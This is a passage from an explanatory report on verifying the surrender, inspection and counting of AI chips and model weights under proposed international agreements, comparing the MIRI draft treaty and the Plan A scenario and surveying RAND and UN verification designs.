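# Verifying the surrender of AI chips and model weights, by choice and under coercion

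## What surrender means for chips and weights, and what must be verified

Several proposals for controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have governments or companies give up free control of the specialised chips that do the computing and of the model weights, which are the files of learned numbers that the computing produces. Surrender can mean handing an item over, destroying it, placing it under someone else's supervision or taking it out of use. Supporters hope that it would let rival states hold back from dangerous AI development without trusting one another. No general regime of this kind exists, so nobody has direct evidence of how holders would behave under one. The nearest evidence comes from existing government controls on chips, and from weapons that states and private owners have given up, either by choice or because another party forced them.

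### Chips and weights

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the computation a large AI model needs. The US firm Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips. Analysts use its H100, introduced in 2022, as a standard unit for measuring a mixed stock of chips, which they express in "H100 equivalents".

Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, processing large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. In inference, the chips use those numbers, without changing them, to answer a question or carry out a task. Most AI chips can do both, so chips that serve customers today could train a new model next month.

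Model weights are the numbers adjusted during training. A large model can have hundreds of billions of them, yet they fit on storage hardware that one person can carry. Anyone who has the weights and the fairly short program that runs them can use or retrain the model for a small fraction of what the original training cost. Some proposals therefore cover the weights as well as the machines.

The case for starting with chips is that they are hard to hide and easy to count. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board's independent scientists, gives five reasons for focusing first on computing power. The most capable models cannot do without it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are conspicuous. A government can withhold hardware, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Inspectors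 can measure computing power in chips, memory or operations per second. Finally, very few firms supply it, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

The Board also points out that current techniques for studying the inside of a model are too weak to prove much about it to an outsider. Inspectors can at least count the chips in a data centre, but they could not reliably work out what a model will do from its weights.

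Counting chips helps control the models that someone might train in future, but not weights that already exist. *Proving the Negative* (2026), a War on the Rocks essay on arms control and AI, also notes that better algorithms change how much capability a given amount of computing yields. A ceiling on chips that looks tight in one year will therefore be looser a few years later, even if everyone obeys it.

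### Four acts that share a name

Handing over chips deprives the holder of them, because a chip can be in only one place, and may make the recipient stronger. With model weights, the holder can hand over a copy and still have the original.

Destroying an item ends its use for everybody. The destruction of chips is simple to witness, because an inspector can read the serial numbers and watch the hardware go through a shredder. It is also permanent. A rival will like that, but the holder will not, because it cannot get the chips back if it later catches the other side cheating.

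Under supervision, the chips stay in the holder's building, often still running permitted tasks, while another party counts them, monitors what they do or keeps the power to stop them. The holder gives up less than under other forms of surrender, but the inspector has more to do and must keep doing it indefinitely. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, and a proposal called Plan A both put chips under inspection.

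Withdrawal from use is the lightest of the four. A firm takes a model off the market, or an operator powers down a hall of chips, but the holder keeps everything and can reverse the decision in hours. Withdrawal becomes surrender only if the holder also gives up the freedom to reverse it, for instance by letting an inspector seal the hall.

### What an inspector has to establish

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines verification as the ability to detect non-compliance, and assumes that one party is actively hiding something. It calls for detection early enough to come before the cheat gains a real advantage, and reliable enough that a cheat would probably get caught. For surrendered items, this requires three findings: that the holder's declaration is correct (everything in it is true), that it is complete (it leaves nothing out),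 and that the items stay under control afterwards. Nuclear inspectors already use "correctness" and "completeness" in this way.

Completeness is by far the hardest to verify, because a company that owns 10,000 AI chips could declare 9,800 and keep the other 200 in a rented building in another city.

An inspector can test whether the entries on the list are correct by checking a random sample. If 200 of the 9,800 entries described chips that did not exist, an inspector who picked 100 entries at random and asked to see the hardware would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. With 200 picks, the chance would rise to about 98 per cent. But in this case the entries are accurate, and the company has left 200 other chips off the list. Even if the inspector checked all 9,800 entries and found every chip in its rack with the right serial number, that would reveal nothing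 about the 200 omitted chips, because the inspector can only sample what is listed.

The inspector therefore needs information that does not come from the holder. The obvious source is the manufacturers' sales records, and it helps that there are few chip makers. Suppose the records show 10,000 chips delivered, and the company says that 200 of them burned out and were scrapped. If ordinary failures could account for 1 to 3 per cent of the chips, a gap of 2 per cent does not show whether the company is hiding any, and the inspector has to find out whether anyone kept the scrap. The records would also omit any chips that the company bought second-hand, from a smuggler, or from a maker outside the agreement.

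Searching for the hidden site is the other approach. Wasil and colleagues list five methods that need no permission from the suspected country, and they pair each one with a way round it:

| Method | How a holder might evade it |
|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared imaging | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Keep the staff small and secrecy tight |
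| Energy monitoring | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Use older chips, or make them at home |
| Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |

They argue for layering the methods so that one covers the gaps in another. This is sensible for large installations, but it would do little in the invented case, because 200 chips draw a few hundred kilowatts, no more than many commercial buildings.

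The danger of a gap that size depends almost entirely on the absolute number of chips rather than the percentage, so a tolerance that is harmless for a company could be far too generous for a superpower. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at 40 per cent of that speed, 200 of them would need about four years to complete 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), the figure Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful systems of 2024. If a state with a million chips hid the same 2 per cent, its 20,000 undeclared chips, properly connected, would finish the same run in about two weeks.

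A developer that rents chips abroad may declare every chip it owns and still leave out much of the computing power it can use. War on the Rocks distinguishes detecting a hidden cluster from accounting for a training run that a developer spreads across several firms or countries. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres overseas, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. A list of the chips lawfully in China would omit both the rented and the smuggled ones.

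No inspection can fully prove that a surrender is complete, because that means proving that nothing was held back. Governments therefore have to decide how much doubt to accept. War on the Rocks recalls the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections to settle the question also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checks. Negotiators over AI chips may be similarly tempted to agree only on what is easy to see.

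Control after the surrender is a separate task, because even a perfect declaration describes only one day. Chips fail, operators replace them, and new ones arrive. Inspectors can use seals, cameras and return visits. Wasil and colleagues also list chips that report their own location or send an alert when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose, though they caution that it is unknown how well some of this hardware works in practice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed widely about whether verification hardware could work between rival states. Optimists expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible. Weights pose a more basic problem, because a single copy made before the surrender is enough to defeat it.

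### From voluntary to coerced surrender

The surrender is voluntary if the company with 10,000 chips gives them up because its directors think the work is too dangerous, and nobody has threatened it with force or punishment for keeping them. It is bargained if the company gives them up in exchange for money, a security promise or a competitor's agreement to do the same. It is coerced if the company gives them up because refusal would bring prosecution, sanctions or an attack.

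These motives should produce different kinds of false declaration. If a government pays for each chip, holders have an incentive to pad their lists with broken or obsolete hardware, so inspectors need to check the lists for correctness. If it punishes possession, holders have a reason to leave chips off the list, and completeness becomes the greater concern. This is only an inference from the incentives, and the record of actual disarmament may not support it.

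Most real cases combine choice and coercion. A government may offer to buy back an item until a deadline and make possession a crime after it. A state that disarms under sanctions may also receive promises of aid. The parties' own accounts are unreliable, because a holder who yielded to pressure would often rather say they chose freely.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a voluntary commitment from a coerced one, even when the pressure is mild. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the one-page text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Yet its main demands, internal controls and outside auditors, also appear in state and federal draft regulations. A company might sign out of conviction or in the hope of heading off a law, and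 an observer could not tell which from the signature. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord does not involve surrender, because the companies keep all their chips and weights.

### The position in December 2026

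As of December 2026, no general regime for surrendering AI chips or model weights is in force. Any such regime would most need the participation of the United States and China. The two countries have talked about AI repeatedly this year, but their announcements concern warnings and principles.

In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. They did not discuss chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Both official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), give the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The American text calls AI "super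 intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for it. According to the US government broadcaster VOA (2026), the emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was still not operational by mid-November, and the governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and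 Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

US policy has been to deny chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, remains the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new rules. Such rules limit what a customer can obtain but do not require anyone to give up chips they already have.

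Broader forums offer little more. In November, ten countries, including the United States, signed a declaration that commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, but it belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes as non-binding. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, which has grown to 37 members and promotes inclusive governance of AI. Ahead of the G20's December summit in Miami, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington planned to press member countries not to create new AI oversight bodies.

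Researchers are slightly further along than governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out three approaches that the two countries could combine, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They judge the mechanisms to be at different stages of maturity and in need of more testing. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency this month, wants an international pact on AI safety in time for the Manchester summit in November 2027. Few people know what form the pact would take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, and it would need approval from both Washington and Beijing.

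## Two plans for placing AI chips under inspection

Two groups outside government have described in some detail how AI chips could be inspected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty written for MIRI, which published it in November 2025 and has since revised it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario with supplements on how its measures would work. Both plans depend on an agreement between the United States and China.

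Both groups fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, because they think its makers could lose control of it. MIRI wants governments to stop work towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. The AI Futures Project wants governments to slow this work, and in its scenario superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. This difference determines how many hidden chips each plan can tolerate.

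### What the MIRI draft would limit

The draft limits training runs by their total number of operations (FLOP). A run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from on-site US and Chinese inspectors, who would first check its code. A run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of any model that predates the agreement.

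Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the number of operations used in training, which can be counted. Their ban starts slightly below the level used for the leading models of August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

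The limit on chips follows from the limit on training. Governments would have to monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. At 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would take about two weeks to complete 10²² FLOP and about four years to complete 10²⁴. The draft gives about a week and two years because it assumes less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform twice as fast.

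Someone who stayed within the chip limit could therefore reach the monitored level fairly easily, but reaching the banned level would be impractical. The separate ceiling for older models is easier to exceed, because by the same arithmetic 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in under five months, or about ten weeks at the lower precision. A small group could download a powerful model and retrain it past the legal ceiling without owning any chips that the agreement requires owners to declare.

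### Declaring and gathering the chips

Each government would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find every cluster above the limit on its territory and bring it into a declared site. By the same deadline, it would send a register to the draft agreement's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. The register would give the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and describe how they are connected. The government would have to update it at least every 90 days.

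A cluster can include chips in different places if a fast network connects them or they work together on one task. The definition also counts the chips' combined memory, to make it harder to train a large model across many small groups of chips. An owner could keep two standard servers with eight H100s each in the same building without monitoring, but a third would exceed the limit.

A government could start by requiring owners to report their clusters, then compare the reports with distributors' sales records, interview technicians who know how to build data centres, and send the police where it suspected concealment. Foreign inspectors would accompany the domestic authorities and check the inventories. Large data centres could stay where they were, in private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues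 do not consider this a heavy burden, because cloud customers already use chips remotely. They suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation.

Gathering the chips makes inspection practical. Inspectors might, for instance, have a right to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and they could tell a government to use fewer sites. Gathering the chips also makes them easier to disable if the agreement breaks down. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a government that knows its chips are vulnerable has less to gain from breaking out of the agreement. But a government that does not trust its rivals may fear that they would use the register to target its chips.

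The draft also makes it harder for a holder to claim that missing chips burned out and were scrapped. A broken chip counts as a working one until the inspectorate certifies its destruction, and nobody may destroy a chip without oversight. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. Once the register exists, every missing chip needs a documented explanation. These rules do not cover losses from before the agreement, so a holder who expected one could hide chips beforehand and claim they had been scrapped.

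Inspectors would track each new chip's processor and high-bandwidth memory through fabrication, testing, packaging, assembly and sale until someone installed the chip at a declared site. A factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The two governments could also cap annual production, so that no country built up a large stock and then withdrew. Tracking looks feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC dominates manufacturing, ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and two or three firms dominate the memory. The main exception is China's own chip industry, which is still developing and whose output inspectors could count only if China let them into the factories.

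Inspectors would also check what the declared chips were doing. If they could not check this reliably, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites that a government has not declared. Scher and colleagues take the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approves these inspections and as a general rule acts only by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, unless the detailed rules made an exception. Both could still use their intelligence services, as Scher and colleagues expect them to, and whistleblowers would receive protection and possibly asylum or money.

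### Searching for undeclared chips

Scher and colleagues do not think a voluntary system could find enough of the chips. Some owners would refuse to take part, and the governments that joined would each assume the other was holding chips back. This is a good argument against relying on volunteers, but compulsory declaration solves only the problem of reluctant owners. If China ordered every Chinese company to declare its chips, the United States would still not know whether the Chinese government had kept some for itself. The MIRI team acknowledges that a country could undermine its own search in this way, so the team also wants foreign intelligence and challenge inspections.

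The chances of finding a hidden site depend largely on its size. The table shows the team's rough judgements and how long each number of H100s would take to complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the same speed and utilisation as before.

| H100s at the site | Time to complete 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard it would be to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 6 hours | Easy |
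| 10,000 | A little over 2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | About 3 weeks | Unclear |
| 100 | Nearly 8 months | Quite difficult below this size |

A site with 1,000 chips would draw perhaps 1.5 megawatts, which is not unusual for an industrial building, yet it could complete a banned run in about three weeks. It could complete five such runs within the draft's 120-day declaration period. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version in which sites with more than 100,000 chips come under control in the first 10 days and sites with more than 10,000 in the following 30. This would deal with the largest sites sooner, but they note that it might also give states more opportunities to hide chips.

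Satellite images and electricity records become less useful as sites get smaller. Informants can expose a site of any size, but only if they know about it and are willing to talk. Sales and production records also work at any size, because inspectors can use them to start from the number of chips that exist and trace where each one went.

This is one reason why MIRI's researchers prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. They also expect better methods of distributed training, in which computers at separate sites work on the same model. A cheat could then split the work among dozens of small sites, which a search for large ones might miss. Chips are also more closely connected to the activity that an agreement would restrict, because a rack of AI chips has a fairly narrow range of uses, while a warehouse that uses a lot of electricity might contain many different things.

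Chips could in principle help inspectors by reporting their own locations. In one design, a chip uses a secret key to sign messages that establish its approximate location, so inspectors would not need to enter the building. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. For chips already in use, an owner who did not want to report them could simply decline to install the software.

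Public records can reveal chip projects when nobody is trying very hard to hide them. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (Baptista) describes a recent Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. Reuters found projects worth more than $3 billion that relied on restricted Nvidia chips, but the documents did not always show whether the hardware was there. One centre in Gansu province expected to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but it was unclear whether they ever arrived. A government hiding chips from a treaty partner would presumably also stop its contractors from publishing procurement notices.

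A finished model may also contain evidence of the type of chip its developer used. Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports on a method by Will Depue, a US researcher. Before training begins, a program fills the model with pseudorandom numbers, and their arrangement depends on the type of chip running the program. Depue claims that traces of this pattern can survive training. Using one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, he exactly reproduced 445 rows of the starting weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An H100 did not give the same result. He found Blackwell traces in six models from four Chinese companies. He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right each time.

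If the method holds up, inspectors could use it to test declarations about particular models. It would not reveal where the chips were, so a Chinese company could have used rented chips abroad. It also would not help with a secret project that did not share its weights. A developer who knew about the test could probably defeat it by generating the starting numbers on a different chip.

### How many chips Plan A expects China to hide

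Plan A accepts that a capable state could keep some chips out of the count. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates, with an 80 per cent interval, that China could then secretly hold between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI-relevant computing power when the deal starts, without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation. If nobody else cheated, inspectors could account for the remaining 98.6 to 99.9 per cent.

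Even a small hidden share would be a large number of chips, because the scenario has about 200 million H100 equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The interval would correspond to between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them. The median estimate for a secret project was about 1.5 million, not accounting for the chance of detection, and the relevant branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000.

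Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Diversion on the scale that Plan A describes has therefore probably happened already, although the smugglers were evading export controls rather than a treaty with inspectors.

The model of covert projects is a best guess by a team whose members had different intuitions about it while writing and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate also assumes that China runs the diversion competently and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. The assumption about the United States is generous. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, the scenario has America making only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally, including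 by trying to thwart it. A slower or more distracted US government would presumably miss more chips.

The assumed one-year head start could also prove too favourable. Negotiations on this scale might take several years and would be hard to keep secret, so China could begin earlier. On the other hand, the estimate counts everything China could take without leaving unambiguous proof. A US government willing to act on strong suspicion might stop the diversion sooner.

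As a severe test, the authors imagine a Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam. The dam could supply electricity without unusual demand on the grid and the water could carry away the heat, so the project would evade two of the search methods listed by Wasil and colleagues. With 500,000 H100s it would need about 750 megawatts, or less with the more efficient chips likely to be available by 2029. The authors conclude that the project would probably fail, partly because somebody would probably detect something that large and partly because it would have too little computing power to catch up.

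About half of the 200 million H100 equivalents in the scenario are used for AI research and development, which gives the open projects a 200-to-1 advantage over a covert project with 500,000. The covert project is therefore expected to progress slowly. To keep its progress slow, the plan is to improve AI mainly by adding chips, which a secret project cannot easily do, and to hold back improvements in algorithms, which it could easily copy.

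MIRI's plan could not tolerate anything like this. At 50 per cent utilisation, 500,000 H100 equivalents running together would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over an hour. The job would take longer in practice, because so many chips are hard to coordinate on so short a run, but a ban at that level would still not constrain whoever controlled them.

The disagreement comes from the rest of each plan. A secret project with half a million chips may remain a minor player if everyone else is advancing quickly under supervision, but the same chips could put their owner ahead of the world if everyone else has stopped. The more the honest parties give up, the more a hidden stock is worth, so completeness is much more important under a strict agreement than under a permissive one. One compensating advantage of a strict agreement is that, with fewer legal chips in existence, a cheat would find it harder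 to replace its hidden ones as they wore out.

### What holders would gain and risk

Under the MIRI draft, a state that joins can keep its chips, buy more and run existing AI models on them. A state that refuses loses access to new AI chips and the equipment for making them, and members could also stop it from renting chips in their data centres. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, the stock of a country without its own chip factories would become less useful fairly quickly. Scher and colleagues also provide for diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If a state seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could take further action to disrupt the project.

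Chip holders would therefore experience the same agreement quite differently. The United States and China would be making a bargain, because neither could easily force the other to accept inspectors. A smaller state would have to choose between joining on terms that those two had largely written and losing its supply of chips. A company in a member state would face a legal order to declare its chips. It might be compensated if it had to give them up, and would be punished if it hid them. Evidence about whether states honour bargains would be of little help in predicting how such a company would behave.

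Plan A offers more to holders who want growth. The number of legal chips continues to increase, and the public gets many of the economic benefits of AI while the most dangerous research slows down. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo said in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Each side could also see the other's AI research, which would reduce the fear of a secret breakthrough, and that fear drives much of the race.

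Under Plan A, each side would put its newest data centres on territory the other could reach, so that either could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. If China broke the agreement to gain an advantage from its new chips, it could expect to lose them. Enforcement would not rely on a court or on the goodwill of the party that cheats. The plan's weakness is that it covers only chips whose location is known, and China would be unlikely to put a secret data centre where the United States could destroy it.

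The growing legal stock is also dangerous. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls it "dry tinder" because, if the rules broke down, companies could quickly switch a vast number of chips from permitted work to the research that the agreement had held back. Another participant in the debate suggested that a country with a superior secret AI might use it to plan how to move a few per cent of the legal chips somewhere safe. Even 2 per cent of 200 million H100 equivalents would be 4 million, several times the covert project's own stock.

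MIRI's plan can cap chip production, so it would leave fewer chips to misuse if the agreement failed, but it does not remove that risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure if the world dismantled both the chips and the factories. They decided against this because they think monitoring can work and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They thus accept a shorter warning time in return for terms that chip holders are more likely to agree to, which is reasonable only if members would act quickly on a warning. Semafor compared Plan A's picture of world leaders setting aside politics and self-interest to a fairy tale, and MIRI's plan would require at least as much of those leaders.

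### When better algorithms need fewer chips

Both plans rely on counting chips, on the assumption that dangerous AI requires many of them. This becomes less true each year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could then achieve in under three weeks what would take them four years today.

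To keep up, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one H100 after three. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, almost two years' progress at the average rate.

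MIRI's answer is to restrict the research. The draft would prohibit or control work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on methods for training across scattered sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The team thinks this is manageable because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Large secret research teams with many chips would probably attract attention, but the MIRI team acknowledges that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might not. Counting chips would not help inspectors find them.

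Plan A relies on openness instead. Researchers would have to make their ideas public, and governments could discuss any line of work that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. A company would have less reason to race for breakthroughs it could not keep secret. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that openness would make matters worse, because if researchers remained free to share what they learned, somebody would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to make very powerful AI on modest hardware. He wanted legal penalties for spreading such knowledge.

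Kokotajlo replied that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and he worried that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out a problem with the critic's own proposal to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. If a laboratory discovered a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know about it, and each could run it in secret. Publication would also make any discovery available to a covert project, so neither policy would keep a useful idea from a government determined to cheat.

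How serious this is depends on how much computing power it takes to develop better algorithms. One defender of Plan A claimed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, a slowdown at the biggest data centres would also slow that progress, and a small secret laboratory would be unlikely to overtake everyone else. He gave no evidence for the figure in the discussion, and a single important advance made without large amounts of computing power could be enough to undermine a limit on chips.

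Chip inspection is still useful despite this objection, but it can work alone only for a limited time. MIRI's plan is more vulnerable if its research ban fails, because its fixed limit of 16 chips would soon allow training that the limit was meant to prevent. Plan A would leave more hidden chips on which someone could run a new algorithm, although the open projects could run the same algorithm with far more computing power. That would keep the open projects ahead in the race, but it would not help if the algorithm were dangerous no matter who used it.

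### Deciding what the evidence means

Someone would still have to decide whether an anomaly was an accounting mistake or a sign of a covert project, as one critic of Plan A has argued. If ordinary failures could account for 1 to 3 per cent of a country's chips, as in the earlier example, nearly all of Plan A's estimated range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent could pass for normal losses.

The MIRI draft settles some of these disputes in advance for declared chips. If inspectors cannot establish that a data centre is following the rules, its operator must turn it off, so doubt counts against the holder. This rule cannot work for a suspected data centre whose existence the holder denies. In that case the accuser has to make the case, possibly by revealing secret intelligence, and may need the accused government's consent to an inspection.

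The available penalties make the decision harder. Destroying a rival's data centres over what might be a clerical error would be reckless, and if nobody believes the threat, it will not deter a careful cheat. Sanctions are easier to impose on incomplete evidence, but a government that expected its secret project to bring decisive military or economic power might accept them. American officials who had negotiated the deal would also have reasons to accept an innocent explanation, and those who had opposed it would have reasons to reject one.

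Some participants in the Plan A debate are more optimistic. One gave spies a better than 70 per cent chance of uncovering a covert project if the great powers had already dismantled their chip industries, and thought both governments would be too afraid of AI to start one. Another replied that both sides would still be tempted despite their fear, because each could gain power from AI slightly better than the agreement allowed. The 70 per cent figure is a personal guess and applies to a world with far fewer chips than Plan A would permit.

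Plan A predicts that better tools will reduce the uncertainty. In its scenario, by 2040, reliable lie detectors and methods of checking AI work without exposing its secrets make it possible to be very confident that no covert project exists. But the deal starts in the late 2020s, when inspectors would have neither. If AI chips wear out after about five years, as one participant suggested, the diverted chips would do most of their computing when governments' means of finding them were least reliable.

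## Checking what declared chips are used for

An inspector can count every chip in a data centre without learning what the chips are doing, since most can both train and run models. Even standing beside the rack, the inspector would learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools.

A developer can also break the rules without training anything. MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes AI more capable, and a developer could have an existing model do some of that research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using automatic classifiers to scan what users type and what the model produces wherever chips run a model good enough for such work. Because inference needs relatively few chips, this check would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

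The operator has to show that it did the work it declared and nothing else of consequence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can verify it, and that investing in verification today can shape which agreements are possible later.

### Four claims and six layers of checks

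*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed design for checking how chips are used. This RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not yet been formally peer reviewed. It deals with large projects, meaning thousands of advanced chips working for several months, so its design might not catch someone misusing the 17th chip under MIRI's limit of 16.

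An inspector would have to test four claims:

1. The operator really did the work it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. The operator has no undeclared data centre in which to do one.

A company that secretly trained on banned data would fail on the first claim, and one that openly declared a model but skipped a compulsory safety test would fail on the second. A careful cheat will look for the claim that inspectors test least well. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat would build the data centre. The cheat could also combine several violations that are each too small to notice.

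Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks:

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Each chip signs a record of the code, data and model it used | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips send one another | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
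| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signals, which inspectors compare with the declared work | Readings are imprecise, and some of the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately, perhaps for a reward | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
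| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

They call the layers largely independent, and each could in principle test all four claims. In practice, several depend on another layer. A power meter can show that a chip was busy but not what it was running, so the meters need recomputation, in which inspectors rerun part of the declared work to check whether it gives the declared result. Taps farther from the chips capture only some of the traffic and would mostly supplement recomputation. Chips that block forbidden work would help only after inspectors had traced the factories and the older chips without this feature.

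Whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants strengthen the technical layers, because a state that tampered with thousands of chips or sensors would need many people's help. But one carefully chosen team could defeat all three at once, so the six layers offer fewer than six independent chances of detection. Large projects do involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Those numbers could fall as AI does more of the engineering.

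The human layers are also the closest to ready, since governments already run whistleblower programmes, interviews and spy agencies. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of those answers are still theoretical. They expect a determined state could get round both the on-chip and off-chip layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's shorter list also mixes human and technical measures: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what a developer did, and protection for whistleblowers.

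### Following one training job

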